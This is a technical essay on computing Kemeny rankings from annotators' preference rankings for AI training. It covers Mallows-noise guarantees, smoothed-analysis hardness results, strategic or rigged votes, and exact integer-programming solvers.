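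Given enough annotators, none of these methods is necessary, because the majority will very likely be right on every pair. Suppose each annotator orders neighbouring responses correctly 84% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard probability bound, 29 annotators are enough for a 95% chance that the majority is right on all 36 pairs of nine responses. For 1,000 responses, 70 annotators are enough, although there are almost 14,000 times as many pairs. When every majority is right, a program can find the central ranking by sorting the responses according to the majority preferences.

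### A guarantee based on the average distance

The band in Braverman and Mossel's proofs depends on unknown noise, but a program can also compute a band from the profile. In *Computing Kemeny Rankings, Parameterized by the Average KT-Distance*, Betzler, Fellows and colleagues define d as the average Kendall tau distance between pairs of annotators' rankings, rounded up to a whole number. They prove that for any profile, random or not, every Kemeny ranking places each response fewer than d places from its average position in the annotators' rankings.

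The proof starts from the average distance between annotators, which is at most d. At least one annotator's ranking therefore has a total distance below d × n from all the annotators' rankings. The Kemeny ranking minimizes this total, so its total is also below d × n. But if it placed some response d or more places from that response's average position, the response's displacements from where the annotators placed it would add up to at least d × n. Each place of displacement requires a swap with another response, so the Kemeny ranking's total distance would also be at least d × n, which is a contradiction.

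At most 4d responses can therefore occupy any given position. Betzler and colleagues' program fills the positions from best to worst. For each position, it tries every response that could go there with every set of the other candidates for that position that could already have been placed. There are at most 2^(4d) = 16^d such sets, so the running time is 16^d multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of responses and annotators.

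Xia and Zheng (2020), in *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings*, work out when d is likely to be small. In their Theorem 3, each annotator has their own central ranking and their own noise level φ. The bound d is the sum of three terms, rounded up:

d = (average distance between the central rankings) + 2 × (average noise term) + t

An annotator's noise term is the smaller of m²φ and mφ/((1 − φ)²(1 − φ²)). We can choose the safety margin t. With probability at least 1 − e^(−2nt²/(m²(m−1)²)), the algorithm by Betzler and colleagues takes time proportional to 16^d × d² × n² × m² × log m. If the central rankings are close together and the noise is low, d is small and the computation is fast.

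Short lists are easy even without this theorem. With seven responses and d = 5, annotators agree on about 76% of the 21 pairs. Then 16⁵ is 1,048,576, while there are only 7! = 5,040 rankings to check, and the dynamic programming over subsets described earlier takes 6,272 steps. That first figure greatly overestimates the work, since seven responses have only 128 subsets to try, but a program based on the theorem would still have no advantage over the simpler methods.

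Even d = 5 is optimistic for seven responses. Suppose all annotators share one central ranking and order neighbouring responses correctly 84% of the time, so φ is about 0.19. Twice the noise term is then 4.2, which leaves a safety margin of 0.8. The theorem guarantees d = 5 with 95% probability only if there are at least about 4,400 annotators. With 100 annotators, the margin has to be 5.1, which raises d to 10.

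The guarantee is useful for long lists on which annotators agree almost completely. 16^d is smaller than 2^m only when the average distance d is below m/4. With 100 responses, that means fewer than 25 disagreements among 4,950 pairs, or agreement above 99.5%. Ordinary Mallows noise exceeds that limit. With φ = 1/2, an annotator's ranking of 100 responses differs from the central one on about 97 pairs on average. Two annotators still agree on at least 96% of pairs, but 16^97 is about 10^117.

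### Incomplete rankings

Annotators rarely rank every response. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos, 2020) extends the theory to partial lists. In its *selective Mallows model*, each annotator receives a subset of the responses and ranks them with Mallows noise around their order in the central ranking. The model reduces to the ordinary Mallows model if every subset contains all the responses, and to a model of noisy comparisons if every subset contains two. The most likely central ranking is still the one that agrees with the most pairwise judgments.

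Let q be the share of lists that contain the pair that appears together least often. Fotakis and colleagues can find a most likely ranking in roughly m^O(1/(nθq⁴)) time, where n is the number of lists. They can find a ranking that is at least as likely as the true one, but perhaps not the most likely, in roughly m^O(1/(nθq²)) time. The powers of q matter because q can be small. If annotators rank five of 20 responses at a time and the lists cover all pairs equally, each list covers 10 of 190 pairs, so q is 1/19 and 1/q⁴ is about 130,000. A large n partly offsets this.

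Fotakis and colleagues prove that the true ranking can be recovered if the number of judgments per pair, nq, grows with the logarithm of m, and that in general no method can succeed with substantially fewer. In the example with 20 responses and 84% accuracy on neighbours, 36 judgments per pair give a 95% chance that every majority is right. A developer could collect that many for every pair from 684 lists of five or from 6,840 separate comparisons.

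For short lists, the model assumes that the chance of an error depends on how far apart two responses are in the list the annotator sees, not in the full ranking. With φ = 1/2, an annotator who sees only the best and worst of 100 responses gets their order wrong a third of the time, the same rate as for two responses ranked next to each other. This is doubtful because real annotators find obvious comparisons easier, as the summary data showed. Every pair of responses must also appear together in some list, which doesn't happen across a whole dataset because annotators don't compare answers to different prompts.

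### Errors that exact computation can't remove

Even the exact Kemeny ranking for a profile can differ from the true ranking. With two responses, the Kemeny ranking is the majority's choice. If three annotators each choose the better response with probability 2/3, the majority is wrong 7/27 of the time, or about 26%. If each annotator is 84% accurate, it is wrong about 7% of the time. When the same three annotators rank nine responses under the Mallows model, the majority is wrong on an average of 0.55 of the eight neighbouring pairs.

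In the model with one comparison per pair, Geissmann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the two displacement bounds by more than a constant factor. If the error rate is the same for every pair, two neighbouring responses have the same chance of beating each of the others, so only their single direct comparison helps to order them. A list of 100 responses contains 50 separate pairs of neighbours, so at 84% accuracy, even the best possible method would misorder about eight of them on average.

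Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, determined how this error depends on the amount of data. A *minimax rate* is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. For the expected Kendall tau distance from the true ranking, the rates are:

- m/(qγ²) if a comparison is available for each pair with probability q;
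- m³/(Nγ²) if there are N comparisons of randomly chosen pairs.

Both rates stop growing at m², since no two rankings can differ on more than m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the error, and doubling γ divides it by four. To keep the share of misordered pairs constant, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to m/γ². Mao and colleagues reach the exact rates with a method that is too slow to use, but they also give one that takes about m² steps and comes within logarithmic factors of those rates. The faster method scores responses by their wins, accepts the order of those whose scores are far apart, and then recalculates the scores to separate the rest.

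So if the aim is to recover a true ranking, spending more on annotators may help more than computing the exact Kemeny ranking. The case for an exact ranking is stronger if a developer chose Kemeny's rule for its fairness properties, because an approximate ranking may lack them even if it is close to the true ranking.

### Shared biases, split groups and contested prompts

The errors don't have to be completely independent. Braverman and Mossel (2007) remark that it is enough if each comparison is correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ whatever the outcomes of the others. A shared bias, such as a habit of choosing the longer response, breaks this condition. The annotators' rankings then cluster around a biased ranking, so the Kemeny ranking may still be easy to compute, but it will approach the biased ranking instead of the true one.

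Careless or malicious annotators cause less trouble if the others are accurate. With φ = 1/2, two thirds of honest annotators order neighbouring items correctly, so with enough annotators the majority stays right as long as fewer than a quarter are corrupt. When φ is close to 1, only slightly more than half of honest annotators order them correctly, so a small corrupt group can overturn the majority. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) presents an algorithm that learns the central ranking for any φ, but the algorithm is a different rule from Kemeny.

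The assumption of a single central ranking is harder to defend, because annotators show signs of lasting differences in taste and values. Xia and Zheng's Theorem 3 allows different central rankings, but the average distance between them adds to d. If two large, equal groups rank seven responses in opposite orders, that average distance is about 10.5. Rounding up to 11 gives 16^11, which is about 18 trillion. The same paper also proves hardness when an adversary can choose the annotators' distributions more freely.

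The Mallows model also fits long lists poorly. In the model, with φ fixed, annotators agree on a larger share of pairs as the list gets longer, but Boehmer and colleagues found that disagreement stayed about the same in rankings of American football teams, Spotify songs and Tour de France cyclists. For Spotify, the best-fitting φ rose from about 0.6 with 50 to 60 songs to about 0.8 with 160. Model responses probably behave similarly, because an extra response from the same model is as likely to land in the middle of the ranking as at the bottom.

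This weakens the guarantee for complete rankings. To keep disagreement constant, φ has to approach 1 as the list grows, and θ then shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The factor 2^O(1/θ²) in Braverman and Mossel's running time becomes 2^O(m²), which is worse than trying every subset. The theorem therefore no longer shows that such profiles are easy, though this doesn't prove they are hard. The guarantee for single comparisons doesn't have this problem, because a constant γ implies a constant level of disagreement. But it fails if some pairs are true toss-ups, like the two summaries that split annotators 11 to 11, because γ is then zero.

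Noise also varies between prompts. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a sum such as 1 + 1, on which people agree, with the question of which US city is the best to live in. It gives each prompt its own φ in a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It gives less weight to comparisons on prompts with a high φ. The paper estimates φ from how spread out a language model's predictions are, not from disagreement between annotators, so φ only indirectly measures the noise in human rankings.

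If a developer ranks the responses to each prompt separately, this variation doesn't change which ranking is most likely, because the Kemeny ranking is the most likely one for every φ below 1. It does change how reliable that ranking is. Three annotators may produce a reliable order for answers to a factual question and a nearly random one for answers about the best city, but the Kemeny rule returns a ranking in both cases.

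## Annotators whose tendencies are chosen by an adversary

Braverman and Mossel's algorithms find a Kemeny ranking quickly because all the annotators' random errors are centered on one shared ranking. Lirong Xia and Weiqiang Zheng proved that the problem is hard, even with random errors, if an adversary, an imaginary opponent who wants the computation to be slow, can give each annotator a different central ranking. Their proofs use an enormous number of annotators in a very precise arrangement, and nobody seems to have reported a preference dataset that resembles it.

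### The semi-random model

The model is based on *smoothed analysis*, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some specially built inputs. They let an adversary choose the input and then added a little random noise to it. With the noise, the expected running time is polynomial, because the noise almost always removes whatever made the input hard.

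Baumeister, Hogrebe and Rothe (2020), in *Towards Reality*, proposed the same approach for voting. They describe hard inputs as islands in an ocean of easy ones, so slightly disturbing a hard input will probably produce an easy one. Votes seem to suit this picture because people change their minds. As a precedent they cite graph colouring, the problem of deciding whether k colours are enough to give every two joined points different colours. If noise adds and removes connections at random, a large graph almost certainly contains k + 1 points that are all joined to each other, and a program can quickly rule out a colouring with k colours by finding such a group.

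Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, set out the semi-random model that the hardness theorems use, in which an adversary picks each annotator's distribution over rankings from a permitted set. If the set contains only the uniform distribution, the model is Impartial Culture. If, for every ranking, the set contains a distribution that always produces it, the adversary can choose each annotator's exact ranking, and the model is worst-case analysis. In the Mallows version, the adversary chooses each annotator's central ranking and sometimes the noise level φ, within limits.

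Xia used the model to study Condorcet cycles on a list of fixed length. As the number of annotators grows, the chance of a cycle under the adversary's best choice either shrinks exponentially or doesn't shrink to zero. With Mallows noise, the chance shrinks exponentially if all annotators must have the same central ranking, but the adversary can make a cycle almost certain if the central rankings may differ.

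### The 2020 theorem

Xia and Zheng proved their first hardness theorem in the 2020 paper that also contains their guarantee for annotators with similar central rankings. It applies to any set of permitted distributions that meets three conditions:

- A program can draw a ranking from each distribution in polynomial time.
- Renaming the responses in a permitted distribution gives another permitted distribution.
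- In some permitted distribution, there are three responses for which the expected margins of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at least a constant divided by m^k, for some fixed k.

The expected margin is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response minus the probability that they prefer the second. Mallows models with φ below 1 meet the conditions with k = 0, and Luce models also meet them if the adversary can vary the weights.

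Under these conditions, if some algorithm finds a Kemeny ranking in expected polynomial time whatever the adversary chooses, then NP = RP, which few researchers expect. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some randomised polynomial-time algorithm never gives a false "yes" and finds a true "yes" at least half the time. Twenty independent runs reduce the chance of missing a "yes" to about one in a million, so if NP = RP, every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time with a very small chance of error.

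### How random errors can produce a cycle

An annotator in the Mallows model has no cyclic tendencies. For example, with φ = 1/2 and the central ranking A B C, the expected margins are 1/3 for A over B, 1/3 for B over C and 11/21 for A over C, which all agree with the central ranking.

A cycle appears when the adversary combines three such annotators and rotates the central ranking.

| Central ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
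|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 1/3 | 1/3 | −11/21 |
| B C A | −11/21 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C A B | 1/3 | −11/21 | 1/3 |
| Sum | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

On each pair, two annotators lean one way and the third leans the other way. The third has the stronger tendency, but the other two together outweigh it because 11/21 is less than 1/3 + 1/3. With 700 annotators for each central ranking, each majority in the cycle has an expected margin of 100 votes, and the chance that all three majorities come out as planned is at least 97%.

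This only appears to conflict with the fast algorithms for noisy annotators. The noise is the same in both cases, and adding annotators averages it out. That leaves one ranking if all the annotators share a central ranking, but a cycle if their central rankings rotate. A larger panel therefore helps a developer in the first case and the adversary in the second.

### From one cycle to an NP-hard problem

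The proof starts from a version of the feedback arc set problem that Perrot and Pham proved NP-hard in 2015. The problem is to decide whether deleting at most t arrows from a graph can remove every cycle. The graph is *Eulerian*, meaning a route can follow every arrow exactly once and return to its start, so every point has as many arrows coming in as going out. Xia and Zheng turn such a graph into a set of central rankings.

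The adversary first needs a cycle on three responses, A, B and C, and expected ties on all other pairs. Xia and Zheng get this by adding many renamed copies of one distribution, with weights that cancel the unwanted margins. A Mallows model allows a shorter construction with twelve central rankings. Each ranking places one of the three rotations of A B C either above or below all the other responses, and lists the others in either a fixed order or its reverse. The two orders cancel the expected margins among the other responses, and the two placements cancel their expected margins against A, B and C. With φ = 1/2, the three expected margins in the cycle are each 4/7, summed over the twelve rankings.

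An Eulerian graph splits into cycles that share no arrows, and each cycle longer than a triangle is a sum of triangles. For example, the cycle from A to B to C to D and back to A is the sum of the triangles A to B to C to A and A to C to D to A, because their arrows between A and C point in opposite directions and cancel. For m responses, this takes at most m(m − 1)/2 triangles. Adding up the triangles' central rankings gives expected margins that are equal on all the arrows of the graph and zero everywhere else.

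The adversary then repeats this arrangement until it has about m^11 annotators in the Mallows case, or m^(11+2k) in general. The margins in the random sample are so close to their expected values that a Kemeny ranking of the sample must also reverse the fewest arrows in the original graph.

Suppose that a fast algorithm exists. The reduction draws a sample and runs the algorithm for up to three times its expected running time, which is enough for it to finish with probability at least two thirds. If the resulting ranking reverses at most t arrows of the graph, the answer is "yes", and the ranking is the proof. If a solution exists, the procedure finds one with probability nearly two thirds or more. This puts an NP-hard problem in RP, so NP = RP.

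The argument also rules out even algorithms that are fast on only two thirds of the samples, because the reduction can abandon slow runs. The hardness therefore doesn't come from a few unlucky draws that raise the average running time.

### A definition that makes brute force efficient

Baumeister and colleagues had suggested using a different definition of smoothed efficiency, which Markus Bläser and Bodo Manthey had developed for discrete inputs such as graphs. Xia and Zheng found that trying all m! rankings counts as efficient under that definition.

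The definition doesn't require the expected running time itself to be polynomial. An algorithm qualifies if, for some positive exponent ε, the expected value of (running time)^ε is at most proportional to

input length × number of possible profiles × probability of the likeliest profile

With uniform noise, the last two factors multiply to 1. With mild noise, the most likely profile is far more probable than the average one, so the product of the two factors can be very large. For one annotator, 32 responses and φ = 1/2, there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible rankings, and the most likely has a probability of about one in a billion, so the allowance exceeds 10²⁶. Brute force takes about 10³⁸ steps, but with ε = 1/2 only the square root counts, which is about 10¹⁹ and well within the allowance.

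Xia and Zheng conclude that voting needs a different theory, though they don't reject the definition outright. Like Spielman and Teng, they use ordinary expected running time in their hardness theorem, so a claim that Kemeny is "smoothed polynomial" means little without a stated definition.

### Annotators who rank almost at random

Finding a Kemeny ranking is at least as hard as deciding whether some ranking has a total distance of at most b, so the 2020 theorem left open whether the decision problem is easy. Xia and Zheng (2022) proved in *Beyond the Worst Case* that the decision problem is also hard, even when the adversary has very little influence.

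In this model, the adversary assigns a ranking to each annotator. The annotator submits it with probability 1 − α and otherwise draws one of the m! rankings of the m responses uniformly at random. The problem stays hard even if 1 − α is only 1/m^d, for any constant d. With 100 responses, that probability is 1% for d = 1 and 0.01% for d = 2. An algorithm that answered correctly in polynomial time with probability at least 1 − 1/m, and otherwise reported failure, would imply NP = ZPP. Most researchers doubt this equality too, since ZPP contains only problems that randomised algorithms can solve without errors in expected polynomial time.

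Such weak influence is enough because the number of annotators can grow. If a million annotators each have an expected margin of 1% on some pair, the expected total margin is 10,000 votes, while chance typically moves the actual total by about 1,000. The proof uses on the order of m^(13+2d) annotators. Because a yes-or-no algorithm doesn't return a ranking for the reduction to check, Xia and Zheng set b between the total distances that correspond to t and t + 1 reversed arrows. They accept a "no" only if the sampled margins are close to the expected ones.

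Dodgson's rule, the method by Lewis Carroll that Bartholdi and colleagues studied, behaves differently. A response's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps between neighbours in the annotators' rankings that would make it beat every other response by majority. Computing the winner is as hard as for Kemeny in the worst case. But if 1 − α is at most 1/m, a simple greedy algorithm finds the score with probability at least

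1 − 2(m − 1) × e^(−n/(72m²))

Suppose response A needs extra votes to beat B. If an annotator ranks B directly above A, swapping the two gives A one more vote and affects no other comparison. In nearly random rankings of m responses, about n/m of the n annotators have B directly above A, while A's expected shortfall is at most about n/(2m) votes. There are enough such swaps against every opponent, so the algorithm only has to add up the shortfalls. The formula gives a 99% success rate with about 54,000 annotators for ten responses and about 7 million for 100.

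More annotators make Dodgson's rule easier to compute because they supply more of these swaps. They don't help the Kemeny rule in this way, because it depends only on the margins, and extra annotators reproduce the adversary's margins more accurately. But Dodgson's advantage disappears if annotators' top choices are stable and only the lower places are random. Adding responses at the bottom of every ranking doesn't change the Dodgson scores of the responses above them, so the adversary can place a hard profile at the top, where the noise doesn't affect it.

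### The average-case conjecture

At α = 1, the adversary has no influence and the model becomes Impartial Culture, in which annotators rank uniformly at random. The hardness proofs then fail because there is no cyclic tendency for them to amplify. Xia and Zheng conjecture that the Kemeny decision problem remains hard on average, while the score for another NP-hard rule, Young's, becomes easy to compute with high probability. Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture by December 2026, so it is not established whether the Kemeny problem is easy or hard on average for these annotators.

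Research on hidden rankings starts with the easier cases, where comparisons are clearly more reliable than chance. With one comparison per pair, each correct with probability 1/2 + γ, Braverman and Mossel's result requires a constant γ. Kunisky and colleagues cite a 2017 algorithm that finds the exact optimum even if γ shrinks as the number of responses, m, grows, as long as γ stays above a constant times (log log m / log m)^(1/6). This limit falls by only about 9% as m goes from 100 to a million, so the guarantee leaves out a wide range of γ above 0, the value at which every comparison is a coin flip.

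At γ = 0, finding the best ranking matters little in practice. *All feedback arc sets of a random Turán tournament* (2021) shows that when comparisons are coin flips, the best ranking of m items still contradicts about half of them minus C × m^1.5, where nobody knows the exact value of C. Its advantage over an arbitrary ranking, as a share of all comparisons, therefore shrinks like 1/√m. Because the annotators had no preferences, this advantage reflects only chance.

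### What the number of annotators implies

The proofs do not cover panels of ordinary size. Ignoring constants, the next table compares the number of annotators in the 2020 proof, m^11, with the number of steps that dynamic programming over subsets takes for the same list.

| Responses (m) | Annotators in the proof (m^11) | Steps to find a Kemeny ranking (2^m × m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 × 10⁷ | 800 |
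| 8 | 8.6 × 10⁹ | 16,384 |
| 10 | 10¹¹ | 102,400 |
| 20 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 10²² | 1.3 × 10³⁴ |

Eight responses would require more annotators than there are people, yet a computer can rank them almost instantly. At 100 responses, this method cannot feasibly compute the ranking, but nobody could recruit enough annotators either. The 2022 proof uses even more annotators, about 10¹⁵ for ten responses when d = 1.

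These numbers are sufficient for the proofs but are not known to be necessary. With m^K annotators, each arrow has an expected margin of about m^(K−2), and Xia and Zheng allow the random deviations on all pairs to add up to about m^((K+5)/2). The margin exceeds these deviations if K is above 9, and they chose 11 for convenience. A more careful argument might reduce the exponent further. The number is still very large for the shorter construction with twelve central rankings. For ten responses and φ = 1/2, a standard probability bound shows that about 17 billion annotators are enough for a 99% chance that noise leaves the answer unchanged.

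The number also depends on how noisy the annotators are. If the adversary could choose φ below 1/(6m), three annotators would all submit their central rankings at least half the time, and the adversary could use the three-annotator profiles that Peters and Madarasi constructed. But Madarasi's smallest profile has 61,460 responses, so φ would have to be below about 0.000003, and people who rank that many responses will make more errors than that.

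Even if somebody assembled the huge panel, which would make the exact Kemeny ranking hard to find, a developer would gain almost nothing from finding it. Every pair of responses is close to a tie, so any ranking is almost as good by Kemeny's own measure, total distance. In the construction with twelve central rankings and φ = 1/2, the expected margins on all the arrows sum to at most n/7, however long the list is. For 100 responses, a ranking that overruled all these majorities would have a total distance only about 0.006% higher than one that overruled none.

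These profiles would also be easy to recognise. Since each point of an Eulerian graph has as many arrows coming in as going out, all responses have the same expected average position. If some responses in a dataset clearly rank higher on average than others, the dataset as a whole doesn't match the construction, although a group of responses with similar average positions within it still could.

### Who could play the adversary

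The adversary is a device for proving theorems, but Xia suggests that it can also represent a manipulator with only probabilistic control over what people report. In preference training, plausible counterparts are annotators who coordinate and groups whose priorities together happen to form a cycle.

Groups of annotators could produce a cycle without intending to. Suppose one response is the most accurate, another the briefest and another the warmest. If one third of the annotators value accuracy most, then brevity, then warmth, another third value brevity, then warmth, then accuracy, and the rest value warmth, then accuracy, then brevity, their majority preferences form a cycle. The groups can differ in size as long as none reaches half the panel. But a program can resolve one cycle immediately. A hard profile needs many overlapping cycles with margins so similar that no choice is obvious.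 No one seems to have found groups of annotators who produce such a profile.

Coordinated voting is easier to imagine, and annotators can have reasons to misreport. Eberl and Lederer (2026) proved with computer assistance that, for four or more responses, no ranking rule can treat all annotators alike, respect unanimous preferences and always make honesty the best strategy. The Kemeny rule has the first two properties, so for some sets of rankings an annotator can move the result closer to their own ranking by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, one strategic annotator can severely damage the model that some existing training methods produce. This result is also theoretical, and it concerns the quality of the outcome, not the time needed to compute it.

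The closest experiment involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models and found that a few hundred extra votes could improve a model's rank. Such an attacker wants to promote one item, which isn't enough to make a Kemeny ranking hard to find. If the majorities among the other items form a ranking, every cycle of majority preferences passes through the promoted item. Finding the set of majorities with the smallest total margin that must be overruled to break these cycles is then a minimum cut problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time.

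An attacker might instead want to stall the computation. This can't work on lists of up to nine responses, because dynamic programming takes the same number of steps for every profile. On long lists, an attacker who controlled several fake annotators could submit a hard profile directly, without needing the semi-random construction.

Working conditions might also bias annotators' choices systematically, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, though it presents this as a hypothesis to test. If tired annotators all came to prefer shorter answers, their rankings would become more alike, making cycles less likely. Working conditions would resemble the adversary only if they pushed different groups towards rankings that rotate, such as ABC, BCA and CAB.

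Developers' hiring practices make such an arrangement less likely. According to Coyne, OpenAI tended to reject applicants for InstructGPT's annotation team who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. If the researchers' preferences form a ranking, and every annotator agrees with it on at least 75% of the pairs of responses they judge, that ranking contradicts at most 25% of the panel's pairwise judgments. In the adversary's profiles, every possible ranking contradicts close to 50% of them.

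## Ranking dozens to thousands of responses at once

At least two AI pipelines produce lists too long for dynamic programming over subsets. GRPO can sample 64 responses to a single training prompt, and Chatbot Arena ranks many models in a single list, with 129 in the votes used for the rigging study. Neither computes a Kemeny ranking, since GRPO works with scores and Chatbot Arena fits a score to each model. But a developer who wanted one could usually compute it, because exact solvers now rank most lists of a few hundred items within seconds if annotators have compared every pair.

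### Splitting the list and settling pairs

A long list of responses can often be split into shorter ones. If the responses form two groups, and every response in the upper group beats every response in the lower group by majority, then every Kemeny ranking puts the whole upper group first. Otherwise some lower response would sit directly above an upper one, and swapping the two would reduce the total distance by their margin without affecting any other pair. The same argument works for any number of groups, so a program can rank each group separately and join the results.

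Finding the groups takes about m² steps for m responses. The program sorts the responses by number of majority wins and merges neighbouring groups wherever a lower response beats or ties a higher one. If 500 responses split into 50 groups of ten, dynamic programming needs only about five million steps to rank the responses within every group.

A program can also settle single pairs inside a group. The shortcut for three annotators, which fixes every pair outside the three-cycles, fails for larger panels. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, give a test that works for any number of annotators. Take a ranking that places y above x, with some other responses in between. There are two obvious ways to repair it:

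- Moving y to just below x gains the margin of x over y but loses the margin of y over each response in between.
- Moving x to just above y gains the same margin but loses the margin of each response in between over x.

If either move lowers the total distance, the ranking wasn't a Kemeny ranking. Let δ(a, b) be the margin of a over b, which is negative if the majority prefers b. Then x comes above y in every Kemeny ranking if some α between 0 and 1 satisfies

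δ(x, y) > sum over z of max(0, α × δ(y, z) + (1 − α) × δ(z, x))

where z runs over all responses that could still lie between the two. The condition makes a weighted average of the two net gains positive, so at least one of the moves must help.

In the earlier example with seven annotators, A beats B and B beats C by margins of 3, and C beats A by a margin of 1. Only C can lie between B and A. With α = 0, the right-hand side is 1, which is less than 3, so A ranks above B. The same calculation puts B above C. The full Kemeny ranking is therefore A, B, C, even though a majority prefers C to A. If all three margins were 1, the test would correctly leave every pair undecided, because the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would be equally good.

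Each settled pair can show that some response doesn't lie between two others, so the program repeats the test until it settles no more pairs. It then splits the list again, using both the settled pairs and the majorities. Phung and Hamel measured the combined effect of these steps and some further refinements on artificial lists of 500 items that ten annotators ranked with Mallows noise.

| Noise (φ) | Pairs settled | Largest group, using majorities alone | Largest group, using settled pairs too |
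|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 27 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 58 | 17 |
| 0.85 | 99.6% | 206 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 98.9% | 484 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 95.0% | 500 | 496 |

The last row shows that the share of settled pairs can be a misleading measure of difficulty. Even at φ = 0.95, an annotator's ranking differs from the central one on only about 7% of pairs, and the program settles 95% of all pairs, but the remaining 5% link almost all the responses together.

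### Integer programming

Integer programming deals with the groups that remain. For each pair of responses it uses a variable, above(a, b), which is 1 if a comes above b and 0 if not. The program minimises the total distance under two conditions:

above(a, b) + above(b, a) = 1

above(a, b) + above(b, c) + above(c, a) ≥ 1

The second condition excludes cycles, because the sum is zero only if b comes above a, c above b and a above c.

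A solver first lets the variables take fractional values between 0 and 1, which makes the problem a linear program that it can solve in polynomial time. The optimal value is a lower bound on the total distance. If all the variables are whole numbers, they describe a Kemeny ranking. If not, the solver sets one fractional variable to 0 and then to 1, solves both versions, and drops any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best ranking it has found. The number of branches can grow exponentially, so NP-hardness could make this search slow.

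The number of conditions is a problem even without much branching. Each group of three responses adds two conditions to prevent cycles, so there are 323,400 conditions for 100 responses and about 332 million for 1,000. Splitting the 1,000 responses into ten groups of 100 cuts the total to about 3.2 million.

### How long exact solvers take

In 2010, Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier computed exact rankings of more than 100 items from real web search and sports data in *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation*. Phung and Hamel used a much larger collection of about 5,300 profiles, each with at least 20 items, from PrefLib, a public library of rankings and votes. They gave the solver 300 seconds per profile on a MacBook Air.

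The next table shows the noisiest profiles, those with an estimated φ above 0.9. Times are averages and include preparation. The standard method splits the list by majorities and solves each group with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

| Items | Profiles | Largest group before and after settling pairs | Phung and Hamel's method | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–80 | 6 | 71 → 67 | 0.3 s | 4.4 s |
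| 81–120 | 51 | 97 → 90 | 0.9 s | 10 s |
| 121–160 | 36 | 133 → 127 | 2.0 s | 27 s |
| 161–700 | 199 | 126 → 78 | 2.2 s | 41 s |
| 321–1,080 | 569 | 314 → 225 | 3.5 s | Not run |

The last row covers lists with a group of more than 200 items, for which the standard method often ran out of time. Phung and Hamel's method exceeded 300 seconds on only four PrefLib profiles, all with groups of that size. Lists in this row average 356 items, and few are near the upper limit of 1,080.

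These times suggest that integer programming can rank a GRPO group of 64 responses, which is far too many for dynamic programming. At 0.3 seconds per prompt, it would rank the groups for 10,000 prompts in about 50 minutes on the same laptop. However, this estimate is based on six profiles, and AI judges that contradict themselves could produce harder ones.

The artificial data give some idea of which profiles take too long to solve. Phung and Hamel generated 2,400 profiles of 100 items, with 5 to 20 annotators and φ from 0.75 to 0.98. Only four profiles exceeded the time limit, and all four had five annotators and φ = 0.98, where rankings are close to random.

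### What made instances easy or hard in 2012

In 2012, Ali and Meila reached a similar conclusion about agreement. They ran their algorithms on 49 datasets. For 37 of them, they sent a query to four search engines and merged the top 100 results from each, which gave lists of 275 to 348 pages. Another dataset came from women's giant slalom races, with 59 skiers and 16 rankings, and the rest were artificial.

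The integer programming solver found the optimum every time. On the web searches, even the linear program that allowed fractional values reached the optimal total distance, so the worst-case difficulty did not arise on these lists. The slow cases were long lists with a lot of disagreement. Across the datasets, the solver's running time rose roughly with the 1.46th power of the number of disagreements per annotator in a quick approximate ranking, so doubling the disagreements multiplied the time by about 2.8.

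The quick ranking came from sorting by average position, a method known as the Borda count. Ali and Meila recommend this method when annotators agree strongly, because it is then practically optimal. They also recommend a fast method when annotators hardly agree at all, because many very different rankings then have almost the same total distance. Ali and Meila consider it misleading to attach meaning to any one of these rankings.

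More computation is worthwhile between these extremes, as in the web searches. Ali and Meila favour *local search* for these cases, which moves one response at a time to its best position until no such move improves the ranking. It came within 0.05% of the optimum on average and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than integer programming.

To tell which situation applies, they divide the total distance of the Borda ranking by the sum of the minorities, which is a lower bound on the total distance of any ranking. The ratio was below 1.02 for all the artificial datasets, so the Borda ranking was within 2% of the optimum whether or not annotators agreed. If the ratio is higher, a slower algorithm might find a better ranking. A developer can compute the ratio in a fraction of a second before deciding whether to run one.

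### Guarantees for approximate rankings

Simple methods also have guarantees that hold for any set of rankings. The easiest is to return the ranking of a randomly chosen annotator. Its expected total distance from all the annotators' rankings is at most twice the minimum. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two annotators' rankings is at most the sum of their distances from a Kemeny ranking, and averaging over all pairs of annotators gives the bound. The annotator's ranking with the smallest total distance does at least as well as the average, so it is also within twice the minimum.

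Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved that a Borda ranking has at most 5 times the total disagreement of an optimal Kemeny ranking. They also constructed tournaments, with one comparison per pair, where sorting by wins comes arbitrarily close to that limit. In Ali and Meila's artificial data, Borda's disagreement was less than 2% above the optimum, so the guarantee poorly predicts ordinary performance.

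*How to Rank with Few Errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2007) mentions a randomised method with a factor of 4/3, then proves that for any λ > 0, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a ranking whose expected total distance is less than 1 + λ times the minimum. This is a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*.

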